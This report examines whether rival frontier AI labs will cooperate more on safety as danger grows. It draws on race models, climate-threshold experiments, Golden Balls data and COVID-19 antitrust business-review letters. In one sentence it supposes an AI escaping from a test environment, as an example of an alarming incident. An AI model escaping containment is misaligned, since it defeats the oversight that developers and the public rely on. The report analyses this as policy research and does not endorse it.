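# Will Competing AI Developers Cooperate as the Stakes Rise?

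## What does the prediction say, and how can it be tested?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. A handful of these companies compete for customers, researchers and investment, and the heads of several have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Some researchers and executives make what is called the convergence prediction, that these rivals will cooperate more, and give up more to do so, as the danger becomes plain. Many other people expect the reverse. If the convergence prediction is right, companies will take the most care during the most dangerous stretch of AI development.

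*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counts four labs as the biggest: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, which makes Claude and is led by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Meta also trains large models. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Meta, those four labs and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on voluntary safety practices in September 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

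### Sutskever's forecast

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist and later started a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence, has stated the prediction most clearly. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the world would see "companies that are fierce competitors starting to collaborate on AI safety". He cited a first small step from that year, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. He also expected a "convergence of strategies", in which it would at some point become more or less clear to every company what it should do, including finding some way to talk to the others.

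Sutskever had already claimed in his 2023 TED talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, that people would act "in an unprecedentedly collaborative way out of their own self-interest", and that competitors would share technical information to make their AI safe.

The forecast depends on people seeing powerful AI for themselves. Sutskever told Patel that even most people who work on AI cannot imagine systems much stronger than today's. He said that an essay about a powerful AI may interest its readers, but watching one at work is "incomparable". In his view, current models do not feel powerful to the people who build them because the models make so many mistakes. Once models do feel powerful, he expects every AI company to become "much more paranoid" about safety, and governments and the public to want something done.

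Amodei (2026) gives another reason for restraint to come late, one that has little to do with fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he calls for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains without halting development. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn how a capable system goes wrong. Researchers can learn this from today's models, so he thinks a year of delay would be more useful now than it was then.

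Altman sounded hopeful too. When *Fortune*'s editor asked why he did not get into a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and work out a plan, he replied, "I think that will happen" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

Sutskever has committed himself to less than the full convergence prediction. A company gives up little by sharing safety techniques. He told Patel it would be nice if extremely powerful systems "could be restrained in some ways", or if there were some kind of agreement, but he offered that only as a wish. The only example he has cited that would require a major sacrifice is OpenAI's written pledge to stop competing with a rival that comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) and to help it instead. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*,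 a legal analysis, Felstead (2025) notes that the pledge does not specify which rival would qualify or how close to AGI it would have to be.

The prediction's timing is also loose. Sutskever told Patel that AI that could learn as a human does, and then surpass humans, was 5 to 20 years away, so a disappointing 2026 could not refute him outright. But in the TED talk he said that collective behaviour would change with each generation of models. Several generations have come out since, so that part of the claim can be checked now.

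### Why the opposite might happen

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety:

- the companies trust one another;
- all of them gain a lot if all cooperate;
- a company that cooperates alone does not lose much;
- a company that exploits the others' cooperation does not gain much;
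- all of them lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

Visible danger strengthens the last condition. But a more powerful technology is usually more valuable too, which weakens the second-to-last condition, because the more a winner stands to gain, the more reason a developer has to press on alone while the others slow down.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a race in which every party places enormous value on reaching superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before anyone else. Each would divert time and money from safety research, and the United States and China, the presumed contestants, would find it harder to cooperate on the safety work that both need. Officials might even tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of the AI if fear of the other side made falling behind seem unacceptable.

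In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the term "AGI Racing" for the view that it is in the self-interest of major actors, especially powerful nations, to build highly capable AI before their competitors. They reject this view because they think racing raises the risk of catastrophe by more than its advocates allow, and they question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. They may well be right, but rivals can race just as hard on a mistaken belief. Whether they cooperate therefore depends partly on what they *think* a winner gets, and a frightening incident would not obviously change that. Askell and colleagues concede that being first in AI may bring little lasting advantage, in which case speed is worth less and developers face less pressure to cut corners.

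Other sceptics accept that the rivals would like to cooperate but doubt that they can do so without help. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported the signatories' view that no lab could ease off alone under such intense competition. As the headline suggests, this view treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. If it is really an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, credible promises might be enough.

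There are two arguments for involving governments. Amodei says that some of the more useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" for American companies and will need government support. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so some international deal is likely to be necessary. The US government could remove the legal obstacle by itself, but it cannot bind companies in China.

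Government involvement makes it harder to judge whether the prediction came true. If developers slow down because a law orders them all to, that is regulation, and it gives little evidence of what they would have chosen otherwise. If a government only permits an agreement or arranges talks, the companies still largely decide for themselves whether to cooperate.

### Five forms of cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean anything from sharing a mailing list to halting training. Felstead lists seven kinds of collaboration between labs without ranking them. They fall into five groups according to what a developer gives up.

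| Form | What the rivals do | What it costs each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Tell one another about safety methods, accidents and near misses | Staff time, some embarrassment, perhaps a trade secret |
| Joint testing | Test one another's models for dangerous behaviour, or design the tests together | A competitor learns their weak points |
| Common standards | Adopt the same rules for evaluating and managing models | The freedom to lower the bar when a release is urgent |
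| Pooled resources | Share computing power for safety work, or build models for testing together | Chips and researchers that could have gone into products |
| Limits on pace or release | Slow down, pause or hold back models under agreed conditions | Revenue, and possibly the lead |

The order is rough. A company that tells its competitors about a humiliating accident may give up more than one that signs a vague standard, and a company that tests jointly gives up much more when the testing includes unreleased models. A company can share information, test jointly, adopt standards and pool chips while still building as fast as it likes. The largest jump is the last step, accepting a limit on pace or release, because the company then gives up some of the speed on which it competes.

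Some coordination happens without any agreement, through matching, when one company adopts a safety measure alone and its rivals copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes seeing this in hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press, and calls this mechanism a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

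That account comes from an interested party and rests on anecdote. The mechanism is still plausible. It requires no negotiation and little trust, and it carries much less legal risk than a contract. But it is fragile, because a company that copies a measure can drop it days later without breaking a promise. Matching is therefore evidence for the prediction, but weaker evidence than an equally costly agreement would be.

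### Four tests

The prediction is so vague that a hopeful reader could count almost any joint press release as support for it. Four questions can be used to test it more strictly.

1. **Does cooperation grow after signs of danger?** There should be a visible change following an incident or an alarming result, beyond whatever growth was already under way. If companies react to a scare only by tightening their own procedures, or by speeding up, the prediction fails here.
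2. **Does it reach the costly forms?** Somebody has to give up a release, a training run or a stretch of lead time that they would otherwise have kept, and to do it with their rivals or in the expectation that they will follow. A statement in favour of slowing down does not count.
3. **Does it include the leader and its main rivals?** A company in fifth place loses little when everyone slows down, and may gain. The leader has the most to lose. The narrow gaps between developers make this test severe, because an American agreement that slowed its members by more than their lead over China would hand that lead away. Amodei accepts this limit himself.
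4. **Does it last once defection pays?** Most agreements hold while nobody has much reason to break them. The informative moment comes when one member could win a large prize by cheating, or believes that another member already is.

The questions apply equally well to drug makers in a pandemic or chipmakers facing a foreign challenger, where the outcome is already known. AI developers could easily pass the first question and fail the second. The prediction would then hold for cooperation that demands little of them, but not for cooperation that slows them down.

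### Other reasons for rivals to cooperate

Even if the prediction passes this test, the labs might be cooperating for another reason, most obviously government pressure. When the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace on a single Saturday in September 2026, the midterm elections were about seven weeks away and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Sutskever's forecast includes government pressure, so this explanation is consistent with it. The cause still matters for what happens next, because companies that cooperate to placate legislators will probably stop when the legislators lose interest, however dangerous the models have become.

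Public relations is another possible motive. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned in its headline that putting the agreement into practice would be harder, and EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the companies were making a safety pause or a strategic retreat. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. The challenge is fair, though a company might keep going because it does not trust its rivals to slow down too. If image is the main motive, companies should make many declarations and delay very few models.

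The remaining suspicion is that companies that slow down together are colluding. They spend less, keep their market positions and may shut out newcomers, much as a cartel would want. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of when profit-seeking firms would slow down unprompted, notes critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Signs of collusion would include terms that burden outsiders most, limits that cover much more than the dangerous work, and reluctance to let anyone inspect the arrangement.

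American antitrust law targets collusion, but it can also apply to sincere safety agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits any "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, so a company that pauses entirely on its own does not violate it. Courts condemn some agreements as per se illegal, without hearing a justification. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives price fixing, bid rigging and market division as examples, and Felstead adds that courts ordinarily treat agreements to restrict output the same way. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm; the FTC says that courts also consider whether the agreement is reasonably necessary to achieve those benefits. Companies can request a business review letter, which the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business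 Review?* describes as a statement of the department's current enforcement intentions toward conduct the companies propose. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) cautions that such a letter reflects only present intentions, based on the facts the company has supplied.

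## Does a greater shared danger make rivals cooperate, in theory and in experiments?

In game theory, a greater shared danger favours cooperation only if it grows faster than the reward for winning. A small example made up for this report, including its numbers, shows why. Published models depend on much the same trade-off.

### A race between two developers

Two developers compete for a prize worth V = 100. Each can either race or pace, which means slowing its work to make it safer. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. A disaster costs each of them L, no matter who caused it. The probability of disaster is zero if both pace, 0.15 if one races and 0.20 if both race.

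A developer's average payoff is its chance of winning times V, minus the chance of disaster times L. For example, when L is 100, a lone racer gets 90 − 15 = 75. The table gives one developer's payoff in each case.

| | L = 100 | L = 400 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races, the rival paces | 75 | 30 | −60 |
| It paces, the rival races | −5 | −50 | −140 |
| Both race | 30 | −30 | −150 |

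With L = 100, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing brings 75 rather than 50 against a rival that paces, and 30 rather than −5 against a rival that races. Both developers therefore race and get 30 each, though they would get 50 each if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though both developers know they are running a one-in-five risk of disaster.

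With L = 400, the game becomes an assurance game. A developer does better by pacing if its rival paces (50 against 30) and by racing if its rival races (−30 against −50), so its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Pacing has the higher expected payoff if the developer thinks the rival is more likely than not to pace. A bigger disaster lowers this threshold, from a five-in-six chance that the rival will pace at L = 300 to a one-in-six chance at L = 600. Askell and colleagues make the same comparison in general form. They add that a company that visibly trusts its rival more gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and that distrust spreads in the same way. In this range, the two developers may need only a reliable way to check on each other in order to cooperate.

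With L = 1,000, pacing is best whatever the rival does, and neither developer needs to trust the other at all.

Racing always raises a developer's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, from 50% to 90% against a rival that paces and from 10% to 50% against one that races. That gain is worth 0.4V. Against a pacing rival, racing also raises the probability of disaster from zero to 0.15, so pacing is better once 0.15L exceeds 0.4V, or when L/V passes about 2.7. Against a racing rival, racing raises that probability only from 0.15 to 0.20, so L/V has to pass 8 before pacing is better.

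The developers' choices depend on the size of the disaster relative to the prize. If both become ten times larger, so does every number in the table, and the developers choose as before. This is a problem for the convergence prediction, because more dangerous AI is usually more valuable too. Danger can bring the rivals together only if they come to see disaster as worse, or more likely, relative to what the winner gets.

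The threshold of 8 is so high because a developer that paces alone removes only a quarter of the risk. If one racer were enough to create the full 0.20 risk, pacing alone would remove none of it, and no disaster would be large enough to justify pacing alone. People who say that a careful lab may as well build dangerous AI, because somebody else will, are assuming something like this. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) found more generally that how risk falls as people contribute more can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible.

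The developers may also disagree about L. Suppose one believes it is 1,000 and the other believes it is 100. The worried developer always paces, and the relaxed one races and wins nine times in ten. Askell and colleagues also raise this problem. They note that a less cautious company sees less harm in defecting, which gives more cautious companies less reason to expect it to cooperate. An alarming event would therefore have to alarm both developers to make them cooperate.

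### Repeated dealings

Real developers choose repeatedly, because they release model after model. A company that stops cooperating this year may want its rivals' cooperation next year. When L = 100, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each developer paces until the other races, then races in every later round. Let w be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the current one.

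A developer that breaks ranks gets 75 now instead of 50, a gain of 25. In every later round it gets 30 instead of 50, and those losses of 20 add up to 20w/(1 − w). Pacing is worthwhile if the losses are at least as large as the gain, which means:

w ≥ (75 − 50)/(75 − 30) = 25/45 ≈ 0.56

Greater danger also helps cooperation here. At L = 200, a single round is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the weight the developers need falls to 0.2.

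The weight depends on how patient the developer is and on the chance that there will be a next round. If a perfectly patient developer sees an even chance that somebody will win the race for good in the current round, its w is only 0.5, so it races. Its rival's threat to retaliate later is a weak deterrent because the race may be over by then. If everyone knows which round is the last, nothing deters racing in that round, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the round before it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so nobody cooperates at all.

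It is unclear whether AI development has a final winner. Askell and colleagues call the case for a definite finish line speculative and think the race may be perpetual, with companies always trying to stay ahead. A perpetual race would favour cooperation, but they note that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round. This is a problem for the convergence prediction, because AI that looks frighteningly capable is also likely to make a permanent victory look close.

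Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, found a related weakness in cartels. They modelled firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement because each fears that the others would punish it for undercutting them. Cheating is often most tempting in a boom, because a firm that undercuts its rivals gains more immediately when demand is high, while the punishment it can expect later is no worse than usual.

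The same thing happens in the two-developer game. If the prize doubles to 200 for one round only, with L still at 100, a developer that breaks the agreement in that round gets 165 instead of 100, a gain of 65, and still loses just 20 in each later round. The weight needed to keep both pacing rises from 0.56 to about 0.76. Two developers with a weight of 0.7 would therefore keep their agreement in every ordinary round but break it in the round with the doubled prize.

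In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms keep colluding during a boom by lowering their agreed price until cheating no longer pays. The two economists found the record of American railroads in the 1880s, carmakers in the 1950s and cement prices consistent with their theory. The equivalent for AI developers would be a pacing agreement that survives a boom because its members have quietly loosened the terms.

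In the cartel model, a boom is temporary. If AI developers expected the prize to stay large, future cooperation would also be worth more to them, so cheating would not necessarily become more tempting. The cartel result therefore applies best to a one-off prize, such as being first to automate AI research.

### What the published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Enmity, e, is 0 if the teams do not care who wins and 1 if a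 rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster.

The table shows the probability of disaster from their formulas when μ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, lower enmity (e) makes the race safer, and a worse disaster lowers enmity, which supports the convergence prediction. If winning is worth V, losing is worth nothing and a disaster is worth −L, then e = V/(V + L). So e is 0.5 when L equals V, and 0.1 when L is nine times V. Here too, raising V and L in the same proportion changes nothing. When μ is close to zero, meaning that cutting corners decides the race and skill hardly matters, the teams take no precautions.

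More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when all teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows it has a close rival cuts corners on safety. The leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, a team that leads by 0.3 accepts a 40% chance of disaster, but a team that leads by 0.5 takes no risk.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines states competing for a dangerous military technology. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety to win. On balance, the paper finds it safer for capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own, except in races where a small lead makes victory much more likely. A state that overestimates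 its rival may also put too much into capability and too little into safety. Frontier AI developers that share information about their progress could therefore reduce competition or intensify it. The second possibility deserves some worry because they are only months apart.

A close race may not always be the worst kind. Askell and colleagues think it makes cooperation harder, because each frontrunner has more to gain by not cooperating. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), found mixed results in a model of states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to minimise its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, it uses the technology while still behind, and the shared risk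 falls if it draws level. Chinese developers a few months behind American ones could be in that second position if hostility between the two countries became great enough.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also identifies a risk in cooperating by sharing safety techniques. When competitors are holding back their riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt the competitors to use them. This effect, which economists call risk compensation, offsets some of the safety benefit or even reverses it.

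This effect is easy to produce in the two-developer game. At L = 400, two developers that trust each other both pace, and the chance of disaster is zero. Suppose they then share a technique that halves the danger of racing, to 7.5% if one races and 10% if both do. A lone racer now gets 60 instead of 30, which is more than the 50 it would get by pacing. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again, so the developers stop cooperating on pace and both race. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%, and each developer gets 10 instead of 50.

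This can happen only where fear was already restraining the developers. If they would race regardless, halving the danger only helps. Most AI work now seems closer to that case, so the result is a weak argument against sharing safety research today. The argument would be stronger if a pause took hold.

Rivals might agree to a bargain even when fear alone does not make them cooperate. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside authority to enforce it. But when technological pre-eminence is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within certain limits.

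### Experiments with a shared loss

All these models assume that the players calculate correctly. Experimenters have put people in similar situations with real money, mostly to study climate negotiations.

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40 and asked the group to collect €120 over ten rounds. In each round a player could contribute €0, €2 or €4. If the group reached the target, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. The risk was 90% for some groups, 50% for others and 10% for the rest.

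An equal share of the target was €20, so a player in a successful group would typically keep €20. At a 90% risk, a player who contributed nothing to a group that failed would keep €4 on average. At a 10% risk, the same player would keep €36 on average and do better by letting the group fail. The 90% groups therefore had a strong reason to cooperate, and no player could win a prize at the others' expense. Yet only about half of these groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the experiment. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that contributions increased when the risk was high, but most groups narrowly missed the target.

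Those players knew how much they had to collect, but nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before a catastrophe is likely. In Barrett and Dannenberg's (2012) *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, players cooperated just as well when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure of the threshold for catastrophe.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty it takes. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. Everyone lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips to reach a threshold. The students first made nonbinding proposals for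 a group target and nonbinding individual pledges, then bought their chips in a single round. The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the game, but the range of possible values differed.

| Possible threshold (chips) | Groups out of ten that were sure to escape the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
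| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

In the version with a range of 145 to 155, the six other groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. With a slightly wider range, no group succeeded.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted the break by comparing an expensive chip's cost with its value to the buyer. The chip costs 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of 10 chips, each extra chip within the range cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. In a range of 20 chips, it is worth only 75 cents, less than it costs, so each player does better by free riding, or benefiting from the others' efforts without contributing. Cost and value are equal at a range of about 15.8 chips. Buying enough chips to be safe would still have been best for the group as a whole, because each chip protects ten people.

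The students cooperated less because no single contribution was likely to prevent the loss. A smaller loss can't explain the difference, since the loss was €15 in every version. AI developers are in much the same position. A six-week delay by one lab would probably not prevent a catastrophe, even if a year's delay by all of them might.

Players still bought some chips in the uncertain versions. When the range was 100 to 200, most bought either none or the ten available at the cheap price. Developers who readily share safety information but refuse to slow down would be behaving similarly.

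Two findings make the comparison with AI look even worse. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that uncertainty did the most damage when players didn't know even the odds of different thresholds, and there are no agreed odds for AI. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning partway through could rescue a group. Sutskever expects a powerful AI to play a similar role for its makers.

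Hurlstone and colleagues recruited 240 people and used Milinski's format, with groups of six, $40 per person and ten rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In round six, some of the groups that didn't know the exact threshold received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. A warning that the threshold was between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. A warning that it was between $84 and $156 did not have that effect.

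If the comparison holds, an alarming incident would lead developers to cooperate only if it showed fairly precisely how close they are to disaster. If an AI escaped from a test environment, developers would know that something had gone wrong, but they could still disagree widely about how many more generations of models would be safe.

Earlier experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues review are somewhat more encouraging. People contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none. Talking also helps. In one study, for three rounds, software made three poor players in each group contribute the maximum and three rich players contribute nothing. The groups then tended to stick to this pattern. But when players could make non-binding pledges, far more groups avoided catastrophe, because the rich could show that they were willing to make up the difference. In an AI slowdown,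 the equivalent would be a credible offer from a developer in the lead.

### Cooperation for a large prize

Climate experiments vary the danger but don't include a race. The best evidence on how a large prize affects cooperation comes from *Golden Balls*, a television show broadcast in Britain from 2007 to 2009. The two finalists each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that player took everything. If both stole, neither got anything. They could talk beforehand, but their promises were not binding.

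Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, analysed the choices of 574 finalists in 287 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the largest was £100,150. Overall, 53% of finalists chose to split. The share was 73% for jackpots of up to £500, fell to about 45% as the stakes rose, and stayed roughly level above £1,500.

A bigger prize therefore weakens cooperation, but nearly half of these people still cooperated when a year's salary or more was on the table, which is more than the simple theory would suggest. The rules may explain some of this cooperation. A player who splits against a stealer gets nothing, but would also have got nothing by stealing, so splitting loses the player less than it would in a true prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, a developer that slows down alone could lose its business.

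Whether a prize seemed small to the finalists depended on how much they had hoped to win. A few hundred pounds is a large sum in most experiments, but on this show it looked like "big peanuts", as van den Assem and colleagues put it, and people were happy to share it. In the early episodes, finalists were also more likely to split a given jackpot if the highest possible jackpot had been larger. AI companies that expect to earn trillions may likewise find it easy to be generous with sums that seem small to them today. If so, their good behaviour now would be a poor guide to how they will act when the main prize is within reach, which is the subject of the last of the four tests.

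Finalists who explicitly promised to split were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so than those who made no such promise, but their opponents were no more likely to split in response. Finalists whose opponent had earlier tried to vote them off the show were about 21 points less likely to split, though only 28 people were in that position.

### Students, contestants and companies

Van den Assem and colleagues list the usual objections to laboratory evidence: the subjects are often student volunteers, the task is unfamiliar, the stakes are low, they cannot consult friends or experts, and they know researchers are watching. Some of these objections don't apply to *Golden Balls*. Students on the show behaved no differently from other contestants of similar age and education, but they made up only about 9% of the finalists, so the comparison is not very strong.

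Companies differ from both groups in ways that could make them either less or more cooperative. A frontier developer has lawyers and economists to work out its interests, and directors and investors who may object if it gives up revenue. That should make it less generous than a student with €31. But it also deals with the same few rivals for years and can see what they release, which should make it better at cooperating than ten anonymous strangers. Some AI executives also say they care about avoiding catastrophe for its own sake. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers in most of their analysis, but say they do not find this plausible and that motives other than profit generally push towards more responsible development.

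I would be wrong to carry percentages over from these studies to AI.

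## What did competition authorities allow during COVID-19?

In early 2020, competing companies faced a shared danger far larger than any an experiment could create. Many wanted to respond together but were unsure whether competition law allowed it. Between 23 March and 8 April, authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union published guidance on what rivals could do together.

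The American agencies issued theirs on 24 March. In the Department of Justice and FTC's *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19*, they mostly reminded companies of what was already lawful. Rivals could generally:

- research and develop products together;
- share technical know-how, as opposed to their own prices, wages, output or costs;
- buy supplies jointly, if they were healthcare providers;
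- suggest common standards for treating patients;
- lobby the federal government together about its use of emergency powers.

The agencies also said they would take the emergency into account. For example, companies might need to temporarily combine their production or distribution to supply goods they had never handled before.

The agencies usually take several months to review a proposal, but during the pandemic they aimed to answer requests about public health and safety within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. A favourable business review letter would stay in effect for one year.

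The agencies did not exempt any conduct from antitrust law. They said they would still bring civil cases over agreements to raise prices, lower wages, or reduce output or quality, and criminal cases over price fixing, wage fixing, bid rigging, and market allocation.

### Four American letters

Five large distributors of medical supplies wrote to the Department of Justice on 30 March 2020. They planned to help the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the health department find masks, gowns, gloves and medicines, and get them to the places that needed them most. Five days later, in *McKesson Corporation, Owens & Minor, Inc., Cardinal Health, Inc., Medline Industries, Inc* (2020), the Department of Justice replied that it did not intend to challenge the plan.

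FEMA would direct most of the work, and the department's antitrust lawyers regularly attended the meetings. The distributors also needed to talk when no official was present, so they accepted conditions that applied at all times. They promised not to use the collaboration to raise prices or reduce output or quality. If an agency asked for commercially sensitive information, they would make all reasonable efforts to give it only to that agency and not to one another. They also agreed to dissolve the collaboration once the shortages ended.

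AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, asked on 14 April to join much of the same work. The department agreed six days later, on the same conditions, in *AmerisourceBergen Corporation Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* (2020). The company's tasks included delivering the national stockpile's hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were then trying against COVID-19. Officials told the company how much of the drug it would receive and where to send it, but not what instructions the other distributors had. The distributors could agree on which data fields to fill in for FEMA, but could not show each other what they entered. Unlike the first five, AmerisourceBergen would not help the government with price terms.

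Pork farmers had the opposite problem, because they had more animals than they could sell. In its *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (2020), the National Pork Producers Council reported that about 44% of the country's pork-processing capacity was offline. Hogs heavier than about 330 pounds do not fit the processing equipment, so nobody would buy them. The council expected that farmers would have to kill about 700,000 hogs a week. It wanted to help officials organise the killing and to advise farmers on how to do it.

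The department accepted the plan a week later, in *National Pork Producers Council Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* (2020). Each farmer would decide alone how many hogs to kill, and officials could then tell farmers where to take them. The council could pass on advice about methods and equipment but no competitively sensitive information. It had also promised to prohibit discussion of prices at meetings between competitors. The department kept the right to sue if the arrangement later proved anticompetitive.

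The fourth letter concerned monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made copies of natural proteins that can target a virus. Few factories can make them in bulk, and preparing a factory for a particular antibody can take several months. One estimate of US demand for a COVID-19 antibody was more than 25 million doses. In 2019, Americans had bought about 53 million doses of all monoclonal antibodies combined. Six companies that were developing or planning to make antibodies therefore wanted to compare their manufacturing capacity before they knew whose treatment would work.

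The department's answer, *Eli Lilly and Company, AbCellera Biologics, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech, and GSK* (2020), came on 23 July, eight days after their request. The companies could tell one another about their factories, manufacturing processes and raw materials, and about the capacity each had independently decided to make available for COVID-19 treatments. They could not exchange:

- treatment prices, production costs or the terms of their supply contracts;
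- research and development plans;
- sales or marketing strategies;
- capacity or output for their other biological drugs.

Each company also had to make its own decisions about customers and about investing in more capacity. The exchange could last only as long as the crisis required.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Companies in the EU normally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. In its *Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* (2020), the European Commission offered to reassure them about specific projects through "comfort letters".

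The Commission did not object to companies working through a go-between, such as a trade association that forecast demand and added up capacity without revealing one company's figures to another. It was also willing to go further than the Justice Department did in its antibody letter. Drug makers could exchange commercially sensitive information and coordinate which factory made which medicine, although this would normally be a problem under EU law. The coordination had to be necessary to "actually increase output" in the most efficient way, be temporary, and go no further than strictly necessary to prevent a shortage. The companies also had to keep records of what they exchanged and agreed.

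On the same day, 8 April, the Commission sent its first *Comfort letter* (2020) to Medicines for Europe, an association of drug manufacturers that had applied two days earlier. Patients on ventilators needed large quantities of sedatives, muscle relaxants and other drugs. The manufacturers could jointly decide which factories should switch to making these drugs, supply one another with active ingredients, and move production and stocks to where the drugs were scarce.

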